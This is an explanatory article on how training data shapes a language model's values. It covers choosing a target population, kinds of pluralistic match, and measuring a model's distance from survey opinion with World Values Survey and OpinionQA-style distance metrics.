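# Governing training data so that AI systems reflect the values of the people they serve

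## How training data gives a model its values, and what governing it involves

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Training adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a large body of examples, so nobody writes the rules for these predictions by hand. Patterns in those examples, including opinions, carry over into what the program writes later. If someone asks an assistant such as ChatGPT whether to move an ailing father into a care home, the answer may well lean one way, and much of that lean comes from text and judgments that other people supplied.

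Data governance means the rules, roles and records that determine which data a developer uses, who makes that choice, and who can check it. A developer, a public body or a community might use it to make a system reflect the values of a target population, such as the citizens of a country or the speakers of one language. The developer has to name this population before collecting any data, because every later choice depends on it.

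### Three kinds of training data

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model processes trillions of words of text, such as web pages, academic papers and computer code, and learns to predict each next token (a word or word fragment). In doing so, it learns grammar, facts, styles of argument, and which opinions tend to appear in which kinds of writing. The result is a base model, which simply continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, as in an online forum.

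Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. The data are instructions paired with example answers, and training raises the probability of the model giving those answers. The model learns the form of a reply, including its length, its tone and whether it takes sides.

The next stage is preference optimisation, which uses preference data. These data record which answer a person (a rater) judged better when shown two or more answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a separate model to predict the raters' judgments, then adjusts the assistant towards answers that this model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

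Few developers publish enough information to compare the sizes of these sets. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) gives counts for two of that family's public post-training sets. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) documents a family of Japanese models.

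| Kind of data | Olmo 3 | LLM-jp-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | about 12 trillion tokens, including a late "mid-training" stage |
| Fine-tuning examples | about 2.15 million examples | 5.4 billion tokens per pass, two passes |
| Preference data | about 260,000 pairs | 154,561 pairs for the smaller model, 144,131 for the larger |

LLM-jp-4 had already trained on some 2,200 tokens of earlier text for every token in one pass of fine-tuning. Yet small fine-tuning sets have a large effect. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use a trained model. With a base model, strong scores required programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training (everything that follows pretraining), far shorter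 programs reached the same scores, and 151 kilobytes was enough for some tasks. Pretraining seems to supply most of the knowledge, and post-training seems to make it easy to access. But the tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and the same may not hold for opinions.

### What it means to say that a model has a value

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define a model's values by the stances its answers take, which requires no theory of machine minds. They use questions that call for a judgment, such as "Should grown children look after their parents?", rather than factual questions such as "What does a place in a nursing home cost?" An answer can support the proposition, oppose it or stay neutral. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they ask it many questions on a topic and collect several answers to each. They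 then estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral, and average the results. Those three averages are the model's value on that topic. For example, a model that scored 0.70 for support, 0.25 for neutral and 0.05 for opposition on the duty to care for parents would lean heavily towards the duty.

"Value" in this sense does not imply that the model has beliefs or feelings. Bhatia and colleagues describe latent positions behind a model's answers, but they measure only the answers. They asked 550 questions across 11 topics, collected five answers to each, and had another model, GPT-4o, label the stances. Two of them checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 92 per cent.

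Using this measure, they compared the same base models after fine-tuning on two popular datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and an AI system, while Alpaca is synthetic and mostly about practical tasks. On immigration, WildChat raised one small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of a supportive one by 15 points. Neither dataset is known as a collection of political opinion, so a developer who chooses examples purely for usefulness still influences the stances a model takes.

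Preference optimisation on a standard data set usually changed the model's values much less, because the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same positions, which gave the model little to learn from. One exception was a method called SimPO, which raised support on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built pairs of answers that did differ in stance, preference optimisation could reshape the model's values, though how much depended on the algorithm.

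### From a population to an answer

Any plan to make a model share a population's values has to preserve those values at every step: in the sample of the population's members or their writing, in the data set made from that sample, in the model trained on the data set, and in the model's behaviour.

A user might write that her mother can no longer live alone and ask whether it is her job to take her in. The World Values Survey (2023) asked 3,036 people in China in 2018 whether children have a duty to look after an ill parent. Sixty-two per cent agreed strongly and another 36 per cent agreed. When the survey put the same question to people in Czechia in 2022, 16 per cent agreed strongly, 40 per cent agreed, 29 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed, and about 15 per cent disagreed. An assistant that treats the duty as obvious would reflect the views of nearly all the Chinese respondents but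 misrepresent the Czech respondents, who were divided.

The plan can fail before sampling starts if the developer defines the population loosely, for example as "Europeans". The Institute for Family Studies' *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post-Christian Europe* reproduces a map that a Twitter user drew from survey data. On the map, agreement with a similar statement ranges from 93 per cent in Georgia to 16 per cent in the Netherlands, so a model tuned to the average would not reflect opinion in either country.

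Suppose the developer settles on adults in Czechia and turns to the web for their writing. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made an early argument that web text over-represents dominant views, however much of it is collected. Internet access favours younger people and richer countries, and individual sites are narrower still. In 2016, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men, and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Some older people prefer to discuss ageing and age discrimination on blogs, but the programs that collect web pages by following links are less likely to find a blog that few others link to. This matters for the user's question because the parents' side of the argument may be poorly represented from the start. The paper's case rests mainly on who takes part online and what collection leaves out; later audits have measured some of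 these skews directly.

Filters and, increasingly, other AI models change the data between the sample and the finished data set. A filter that discards every page with a word from a blocklist also discards pages where people use the word innocently or reclaim it. AI models can also replace human raters completely, as they did for LLM-jp-4's preference data. The developers had the model write four answers to each request, and a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored them for usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one and the lowest the "rejected" one. If a request concerned an ageing parent, no Japanese rater had a say in which advice was better. gpt-oss-120b also wrote most of the fine-tuning answers. Liu and colleagues chiefly prioritised openness and reproducibility, and they vetted their sources carefully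 for licence terms, which is a separate task from checking whose opinions the sources carry. Using human raters doesn't guarantee that the data will reflect the people a model serves. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists unrepresentative labellers and almost entirely English data among the known limits of human-supervised fine-tuning.

A data set that contains views in the right proportions can still produce a lopsided model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and trained three models on them through five sequences of methods. On questions that the training sets covered, all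 five sequences left the models more lopsided than the data. For example, if 70 per cent of the examples say that children should provide care, the model will probably say so more than 70 per cent of the time. The pattern held whether the researchers recorded only the likeliest answer or used the full spread of probabilities. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. Sequences that ended in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, exaggerated the imbalance least, and letting the models reason before they answered brought the results close to the proportions in the data.

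A model's behaviour in use can differ from what its training data would suggest. Liu, Xu and colleagues found a weaker shift on questions outside the training sets, and it levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 per cent of the examples. Neutrality was also fragile. In two-stage training, one intervention at the point of use flipped models that began and ended neutral between the parties 58 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for models that leaned Republican throughout.

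A model that passes its final check may still be wrong for nearly everyone. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a simple construction that can be applied to the care question. Suppose half the population lives in the country and half in town, and that 80 per cent of country people and 20 per cent of townspeople think children owe their parents care. A model that gives country users the town's answers and townspeople the country's would still match the national average of 50 per cent, but it would be off by 60 points for each group.

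### Equal accuracy and shared values are different aims

Much of the literature on fair data aims instead to make a system work equally well for every group. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five image classifiers on HAM10000, a standard collection of skin-lesion photographs in which about 5 per cent show darker skin, and tested them on 167 images from a clinic in Bogotá. All five recognised malignant lesions less reliably in darker-skinned patients, though the test set was small and not a random sample. They did so even though the training set's proportions were roughly those one would expect from the patients it came from, given how much rarer melanoma is in darker skin.

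Adding pictures of darker skin to the training data should help a classifier identify malignant lesions, because whether a lesion is malignant does not depend on who looks at it or how many pictures there are. There is no comparable external answer to whether people have a duty to care for a parent. If the aim is to reflect what a population thinks, each group's share of the examples matters, and a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population but supplies half the examples will make the model misreport everyone else's views. Adding examples from a small group, which helps the skin classifier, can therefore make a model less accurate about a population's values. A developer who promises "representative data" should say whether the aim is to improve accuracy for each group or to reflect the views of the population as a whole.

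### Three meanings of "representative"

The confusion is easy to make because "representative" has several meanings. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reviews them, starting from six that the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified in 1979. Three matter most for training data.

A "representative sample" can mean a miniature, in which each group has the same share as in the population. Somebody must decide which characteristics to match, and the groups shrink quickly as characteristics are combined. Three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories already make 54 groups. The term can also mean coverage, where every group appears in large enough numbers to learn from, whatever its true share. Or it can mean a random sample, free of "selective forces", in which nothing about a person affects the chance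 of inclusion. A large random sample comes close to a miniature even on characteristics that nobody thought to list. However, some people decline to take part, and they tend to differ from those who agree.

When researchers call data representative, they mostly mean coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked at 108 papers that introduced new data sets in one track of a leading 2021 conference. They found that 61 per cent appealed to coverage and 14 per cent to the idea of a miniature of the population. Nine per cent, which may overlap with these groups, just asserted that their data were representative.

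The choice involves a measurable trade-off. Using census records for 195,665 Californians, the two researchers predicted income from age, education, hours worked and other characteristics, training once on a miniature and once on a coverage sample of the same size. The miniature gave the lower average error, 0.79 against 0.83 (mean squared error on the logarithm of income). The coverage sample gave smaller disparities between White residents (62 per cent of the data) and Native American residents (0.9 per cent). When the researchers tried the models in 49 other states and Puerto Rico, the one trained on the coverage sample was more accurate in 41 of the 50 places.

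For a population's values the miniature looks like the natural choice, but it leaves very few people in the small groups, too few to know what those groups think. Survey researchers often get round this by over-sampling small groups and then giving each person a weight, a number that makes a judgment count for more or less. The arithmetic, as Wu and Bodhwani set it out, is a weighted sum:

P(answer) = Σ (group's share of the population) × P(answer within the group)

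It holds as long as everyone belongs to exactly one group. Coverage then provides knowledge of each group, and the weights restore the groups' proportions.

### What governance has to decide

The chain turns into a series of decisions, in roughly this order:

1. Whose values the system should reflect, and what counts as a match: giving each answer as often as the population does, presenting the range of its views, or taking a named group's perspective on request.
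2. How to measure those values, and the model's distance from them.
3. Which pretraining text to keep, drop or repeat.
4. Whether to build a new collection where the web holds too little of a country's or community's writing.
5. Who writes the fine-tuning examples, and on what principles.
6. Who gives feedback, and how much each person's judgment counts.
7. How to combine judgments that disagree.
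8. What the law requires, what records to keep, and who has the authority to decide.

Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, addressed many of the same problems as part of a workshop that was training a multilingual model, with more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries. Their approach to governance covers data from creation and selection through documentation and hosting to deletion. It considers the people who wrote the text and the people it describes, as well as those who use the result. The values they propose include consent, privacy, a share in the benefits and deference to local knowledge. They also repeat a warning from earlier work that whoever writes the standards first tends to protect their own interests. An organisation that picks the population, the survey questions and the raters has many opportunities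 to reproduce the values it already had.

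## Choosing the population and the kind of match

Suppose a government wants an AI system to help decide who receives welfare benefits. The designers could fit it to the values of the officials who will operate it, everyone in the country, the people who claim benefits, or one community, such as speakers of a minority language. A reasonable person could defend any of these as the target population, and the choice can change which system gets built.

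Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for a faster decision. In the first of three experiments, 987 Americans, a fifth of them claimants, compared a public servant with 36 versions of an AI program on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Each version was one to six weeks faster than the public servant but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more claims. Among those who answered for themselves, claimants were less willing to use the program in all 36 cases, by 5.9 points on average.

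The third experiment shows how even a modest gap of six points in a hundred could change a decision. In it, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared almost as much about accuracy as non-claimants did, but only about half as much about speed. For each percentage point cut from the waiting time, non-claimants would accept losing 0.3 points of accuracy and claimants 0.2. Taken at face value, these rates mean that a program that halved the wait but lost 12 points of accuracy would be acceptable to non-claimants, whose limit would be 15 points, but not to claimants, whose limit would be 10. In a national sample with one claimant in five, the limit would be about 14 points, so the program would be acceptable.

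The majority is also a poor guide to what claimants want. When non-claimants in the first experiment guessed how claimants would answer, they overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points. In the British experiment, which included 1,462 people and paid them for accurate guesses, non-claimants still overestimated it by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, made no detectable difference. The study's preprint, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), raises the possibility that some designs should put a subgroup's preferences ahead of the general population's and publicly explain why.

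Users are the easiest population to consult, because they already supply conversations and ratings. But the users of a welfare system may be caseworkers, and Dong and colleagues warn that caseworkers can put too much weight on performance figures and lose sight of the public. Residents are a natural choice for a public body that answers to them, though most may never deal with the system. The people a system affects have the best claim when the harm falls on a few, but it is often hard to tell who is affected. A community can share a language or a faith across several countries, and its members may disagree about who belongs.

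### Standing, measurement and combination

Economists and political scientists use the term "social choice" for deriving a group's decision from its members' views. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's values must first decide whose views count (standing), how to measure them, and how to combine them.

His example for standing is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They benefit from speed, while almost everyone else benefits from lower energy use. One study he cites found that programming alone could change a car's energy efficiency by 13 per cent. A designer who lets the car learn only from its occupants excludes everyone else, perhaps without noticing. Elections usually exclude children, yet about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Future generations can't answer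 a survey, so someone has to answer for them, and the welfare experiments give some reason to distrust people who answer for others.

How values are measured can change the result even when the population stays the same. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. If her car recorded her driving, the data would suggest that she values speed, but if it gave her a questionnaire, her answers would suggest that she values saving energy. Both methods are easy to build, and there is some case that either one captures her real view. The problem also occurs in practice. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the annual rates ran from minus 6 per cent to infinity, a rate at which the future counts for nothing.

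Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows what can happen when designers don't choose how to combine people's views. Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, so the most active users had the most influence, and a vocal minority soon taught it obscenities that many people did not want. Counting each person once would have helped, but it ignores how strongly people feel. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything, and two such people can disagree. Voting rules deal with these problems in different ways.

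Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the system and "let the AI figure it out", because the system needs a starting rule about whom to consult. Democracies face the same problem, since existing voters decide who else can vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to grant it. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines how whoever sets the starting rule can also bias the result. A company that wanted a permissive system could consult a permissive population and still claim to have acted honestly.

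### Three kinds of match

A developer who has chosen a population still has to decide how the system should handle disagreements within that population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possible aims. The divided Czech answers on caring for an ill parent can illustrate them.

An Overton match presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model asked whether a daughter must take her mother in would explain why many Czechs think she must, why others think it depends, and why some reject the duty. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. How large that part must be is a matter of judgment. With a threshold of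 10 per cent, the model would include the view of the 15 per cent of Czechs who rejected the duty, but with 20 per cent it would not. The developer may also add restrictions, for example for safety.

With a steerable match, the model faithfully takes a perspective that someone specifies. The user could ask how a devout Catholic, or someone who prizes an old person's independence, would see her situation, and the answer should follow from that outlook. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, also includes fitting a model to a single user's values in this category. The obvious danger is stereotyping. A model can change its answer a great deal when someone mentions Catholics and still not reflect what Catholics think, so Wu and Bodhwani want evidence that the change brings the model closer to the views of real members of the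 group.

A distributional match requires the model to give each answer as often as the population does. Wu and Bodhwani write it as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the group that serves as the reference. P_M is the probability that the model gives the answer, and P_H is the share of people in the group who give it. If a thousand people asked a model with a perfect Czech match about the duty, it would agree strongly in about 160 conversations, agree in 400, take neither side in 290 and disagree in 150.

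This last aim suits a survey simulator, a model that stands in for respondents when, for example, a researcher tries out a questionnaire. The simulator's purpose is to reproduce the proportions of opinions people hold, including ugly ones. The aim suits an assistant badly, because the daughter asks once and gets one answer. Whether she hears that she has a duty depends on chance, and she can't tell from the reply that the next person may hear the opposite.

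For an assistant, an Overton match by default and a steerable match on request make more sense. There is some evidence that people think about assistants this way. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people from 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI model, and found that they often separated what it should do by default from what it should do if asked. Researchers have paid less attention to Overton match than to the other aims. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim and population, counting a paper more than once if it had several aims. Distributional match came up 18 times, steerable match 16 times and Overton match only four times, never for a particular country or subgroup.

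When a system must choose one action, the developer has to combine the disagreeing views into one decision and defend the rule for doing so. The welfare program has to approve or reject a claim, and a list of reasonable views does not determine which. Steering the system toward one perspective only moves the problem to whoever picks the perspective. A distributional match would be worse, because two identical claims could get different results by chance. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn against this randomness where a system's behaviour needs tight control.

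### A perfect average with every group wrong

A distributional match also depends on the level at which someone checks it. In the town-and-country example, the model's errors about the two halves cancel out:

People: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Model: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

Wu and Bodhwani offer this as a mathematical possibility and do not say that they have found it in a real model.

A complete reversal cancels out only when the groups are the same size. If the first group made up 80 per cent of the population, the people's average would be 0.68 and the model's 0.32, and comparing the averages would reveal the error. Smaller errors can cancel in groups of any size, as long as the errors, each multiplied by its group's share of the population, add up to zero. If claimants are a fifth of the population, a model can overstate their support for a policy by 20 points and still match the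 average by understating everyone else's by 5. If claimants were a smaller share, the same 5-point error would offset an even larger error about them.

Developers can address this by naming the groups in advance and checking each one, but every division leaves fewer respondents per group, and a developer who divides finely enough will find differences that are only noise. Wu and Bodhwani therefore also recommend checking questions on which groups largely agree, to catch a model that invents differences between them. Nobody can check every group, so developers must also decide which groups have the standing to get a separate check.

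### Whether a system should mirror its population

Everything so far assumes that a population's values are worth copying. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that copying alone cannot make a system ethical. His argument rests on the distinction between facts and values. The survey in China showed that 98 per cent of respondents accepted a duty to care for an ill parent, but not that the duty exists, because they might all be mistaken. Methods that learn morality from examples do not avoid this problem, since somebody still has to decide whose conduct to learn from.

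People also have preferences about how others should live, for instance about their sexuality, and some people want others to suffer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies this concern to training data, arguing that if most raters do not notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly do harm. It suggests choosing raters from among the people most exposed to the harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. The welfare experiments partly support this suggestion, since the British claimants understood both sides better than non-claimants did. A distributional match would limit the problem without removing it, since a prejudice held by one person in ten would turn up in one answer in ten.

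Power can shape preferences as well. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. A daughter who never expected to have a choice may say in a survey that caring for her parents is her duty, and other daughters will then get the same answer from a model trained on the results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that preferences change as people learn, reflect or take up a new way of life, and that people construct many of their preferences from deeper values when asked.

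The answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied averaged 40 words and came from a survey of about 20 questions that people typically finished in 13 minutes. The researchers call these preferences "top of mind". Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of respondents asked for, at 49 per cent, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. The percentages are rough, because two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately, but the disagreement over what truthfulness means is clear.

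Defenders of mirroring can accept much of this and set limits on what a system mirrors. Gabriel looks to human rights, which people support for different reasons in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. A rights limit would stop a system from endorsing violence against a minority, however popular that violence was. It would do little more, because the most widely supported rights forbid only a small class of acts. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Neither kind determines what the daughter should do. Rights also restrain a government that wants a system to reflect oppressive local practices, and Gabriel denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how AI is used there.

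Developers could also aim at the views people would hold if they were better informed. Gabriel sees problems with this, because the developer would have to correct the preferences it observes, and a fully informed person could still want to hurt someone. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views. He points to the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong, and notes that groups who deliberate can fall into groupthink. These doubts are strongest when a developer or a model guesses what people would think after reflection. If real people meet, hear evidence and record their conclusions, outsiders can at least examine what happened.

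An Overton match avoids some of the trouble, because a model can describe a disagreement without endorsing the majority. It also includes minority opinions, some of which may later turn out to be right. But Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn range of views can create false balance by presenting a fringe opinion as equal to a well-supported one. They suggest telling the user how much support each view has, although in 2024 they thought that models did this poorly.

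The best argument for mirroring is probably that a model that does not get its values from a population will get them from somewhere else, most likely the company that built it. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Gabriel adds that even someone who had discovered the true morality could not expect to persuade everybody by reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it.

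Baum replies that developers impose their views anyway when they decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. He is right, but he also grants that consulting society can reduce how much they impose. A developer who publishes the population, the questions and the groups at least lets outsiders dispute those choices. But the published percentages can look more impartial than they are. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) warns that inequality helps to produce the distribution of opinion, and that a model that reproduces the distribution can hide inequality's role behind "a seemingly neutral account of plurality".

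Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop aiming to match preferences. They treat preferences as evidence about the standards that suit a system's role, and they want the people with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards. They point out that raters already work somewhat like this, since they usually judge whether an answer is truthful or helpful rather than whether they would want it for themselves. On their account, a good assistant would recognise that the daughter faces a hard choice, help her think it through using her own values, and not pretend to know which option is best.

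Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer the usual worry that the parties will never agree by arguing that it is easier to agree on a few norms than on how to rank every outcome, which seems right. They also say that groups can run separate systems where little harm spills over to others, and that developers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept. This last proposal is weaker because someone has to imagine the negotiation, and it will often be the developer. Even with negotiation, someone must still decide who has a stake. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a broadly agreed set of principles may not preserve the disagreements that led people to negotiate.

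A model that mirrors people's current moral opinions may also keep those opinions from changing. Past societies accepted serious injustices as normal, and Gabriel thinks ours may be doing the same, so he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. A model fitted to Czech survey answers from 2022 will keep giving those answers until someone retrains it, even if Czech opinion has changed. Developers can help by recording the target's date and repeating the survey every few years, but if enough people have been asking the model for advice, the new survey may partly measure the model's own influence.

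## Measuring the population's values and the model's distance from them

After choosing a population, such as adults in Czechia, and a kind of match, a developer needs to measure how far the existing model's answers are from those people's answers before changing the training data. Otherwise, a good score at the end might only mean that the model was close to begin with.

To take this baseline, the developer picks survey questions that members of the population have answered, puts them to the unchanged model many times, and records how often it gives each answer. A formula turns the difference between the people's shares and the model's into a distance between 0 and 1. After retraining on the new data, the developer repeats the same questions in the same words, with the same settings, and calculates the distance again. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas,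 and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, set out the sums for different prompts (the text a model receives), and they work equally well for different training data. With d as the distance:

gap before = d(model before, people)

gap after = d(model after, people)

shift = d(model after, model before)

improvement = gap before − gap after

The shift is worth recording because a model's answers can change a lot without getting closer to anyone's. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict how someone from a given country would answer, its answers moved by an average of 0.209 but improved by only 0.019.

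The comparison also needs a control. Bhatia and colleagues found that even ordinary fine-tuning data can change a model's stances, so a developer should train a second copy of the model without the new data and attribute only the difference between the two copies to the new data.

### The World Values Survey

Many tests take their human answers from the World Values Survey, an academic project that has studied people's beliefs since 1981. Its interviewers ask adults about religion, family, ethics, trust, migration, science and politics, often on a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" or from 1 to 10. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Libovický (2026) reports in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* that the survey covers 55 countries and 80 languages, with 1,200 respondents in Czechia, 1,528 in Germany and 2,596 in the United States. Because people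 in each country answer much the same questions, a developer can compare a model with several countries at once.

Political scientists often summarise the results on the Inglehart–Welzel map. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the map compresses the answers to ten questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust, religion, national pride and signing petitions, into two coordinates. One runs from "survival" to "self-expression" values and the other from traditional to secular ones. Any model that answers the ten questions can be placed on the map alongside the countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which five GPT models all landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The map is easy to use but coarse, since a model can be right next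 to a country and still disagree with its people on particular questions.

The survey grew out of a European values project, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) warns that Western assumptions shaped its questions. It may also have left a small language community out of its sample, or left out the topics that matter most to its members. In that case the developer has to write new questions with the community and collect the answers.

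### Two early tests built on polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, had asked people in the United States. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the public and of 60 groups within it. For each question, they read off the probability that the model gave to each answer's letter, which shows how the model's responses would be divided among the answers without the need to collect repeated responses.

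On most topics the models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Training on human feedback made the match worse. OpenAI's base model davinci was about equally similar to very conservative Americans (0.772) and very liberal ones (0.768), on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. text-davinci-003, which had been through feedback training, was less similar to both groups (0.661 and 0.711), with the larger drop for conservatives. It also approved of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, and no large group of Americans is that unanimous. All nine models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

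*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,203 questions from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers put the questions to one Anthropic model. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model also assigned far too much probability to a single answer. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy.

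Naming a country changed the model's answers, sometimes into a caricature of that country's views. About 31 per cent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8 per cent when no country was named, and 73.9 per cent when the researchers asked it how a Russian would answer.

These models are long obsolete, but later researchers still use the questions and the general method. Santurkar and colleagues meant OpinionQA for finding failures and warned against treating it as a benchmark to optimise.

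### A distance for ordered answers

Suppose a survey asks whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent and offers four answers. OpinionQA's formula adds up the two sets of shares from left to right and compares the running totals:

distance = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|

N is the number of answers, F(k) is the share of answers at or below answer k, and the sum runs over all the answers. Statisticians call this the normalised Wasserstein distance. It measures the fewest steps needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where moving one person to a neighbouring answer counts as one step.

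| | Disagree strongly | Disagree | Agree | Agree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's shares | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Model's shares | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| People's running total | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Model's running total | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.9. Dividing by 3, the largest number of steps anyone could move, gives a distance of 0.3 and so a similarity of 0.7.

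Total variation is a simpler measure that ignores the order of the answers. It takes half the sum of the differences between the shares:

½ × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.5

This means half the model's answers would have to change. Total variation suits questions whose answers have no order, such as a choice between political goals, but it can mislead on an ordered scale. If everyone strongly agreed, a model that always said "agree" and a model that always said "disagree strongly" would both get the worst possible score of 1. The ordered distance would give them 0.33 and 1, respectively.

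One weakness of the ordered distance is that it treats every step as the same size, though moving from "disagree" to "agree" is arguably a bigger change than moving from "agree" to "agree strongly". Another is that it penalises models too little for giving only middling answers. In the example, a model that answered "agree" every time would have a distance of 0.23, better than the 0.3 of the model in the table. Total variation would reverse the ranking, with 0.6 for the model that always agrees and 0.5 for the one in the table.

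Neither measure shows which opinions are missing from the model's answers. In the table, 30 per cent of the people disagree with the duty and none of the model's answers do, but a similarity of 0.7 doesn't show this. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three answers and a model splits 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Total variation is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. So a developer should publish the shares next to any distance, or at least list the answers that people give and the model doesn't.

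Scores from different measures are also hard to compare. GlobalOpinionQA uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two and ignores the order of the answer options. For the example in the table, it would give a similarity of 0.49 with base-2 logarithms or 0.58 with natural logarithms.

### What tests of newer models find

Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They compared the answers with those of people in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and French in Canada. The models' default answers differed from the people's by 0.31 to 0.37.

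Some of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers collected only one answer per question in each condition, and a single answer can't match a divided population. In the four-answer example, no single answer could get closer than 0.23. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing prompts than for judging how far a model's values are from the population's.

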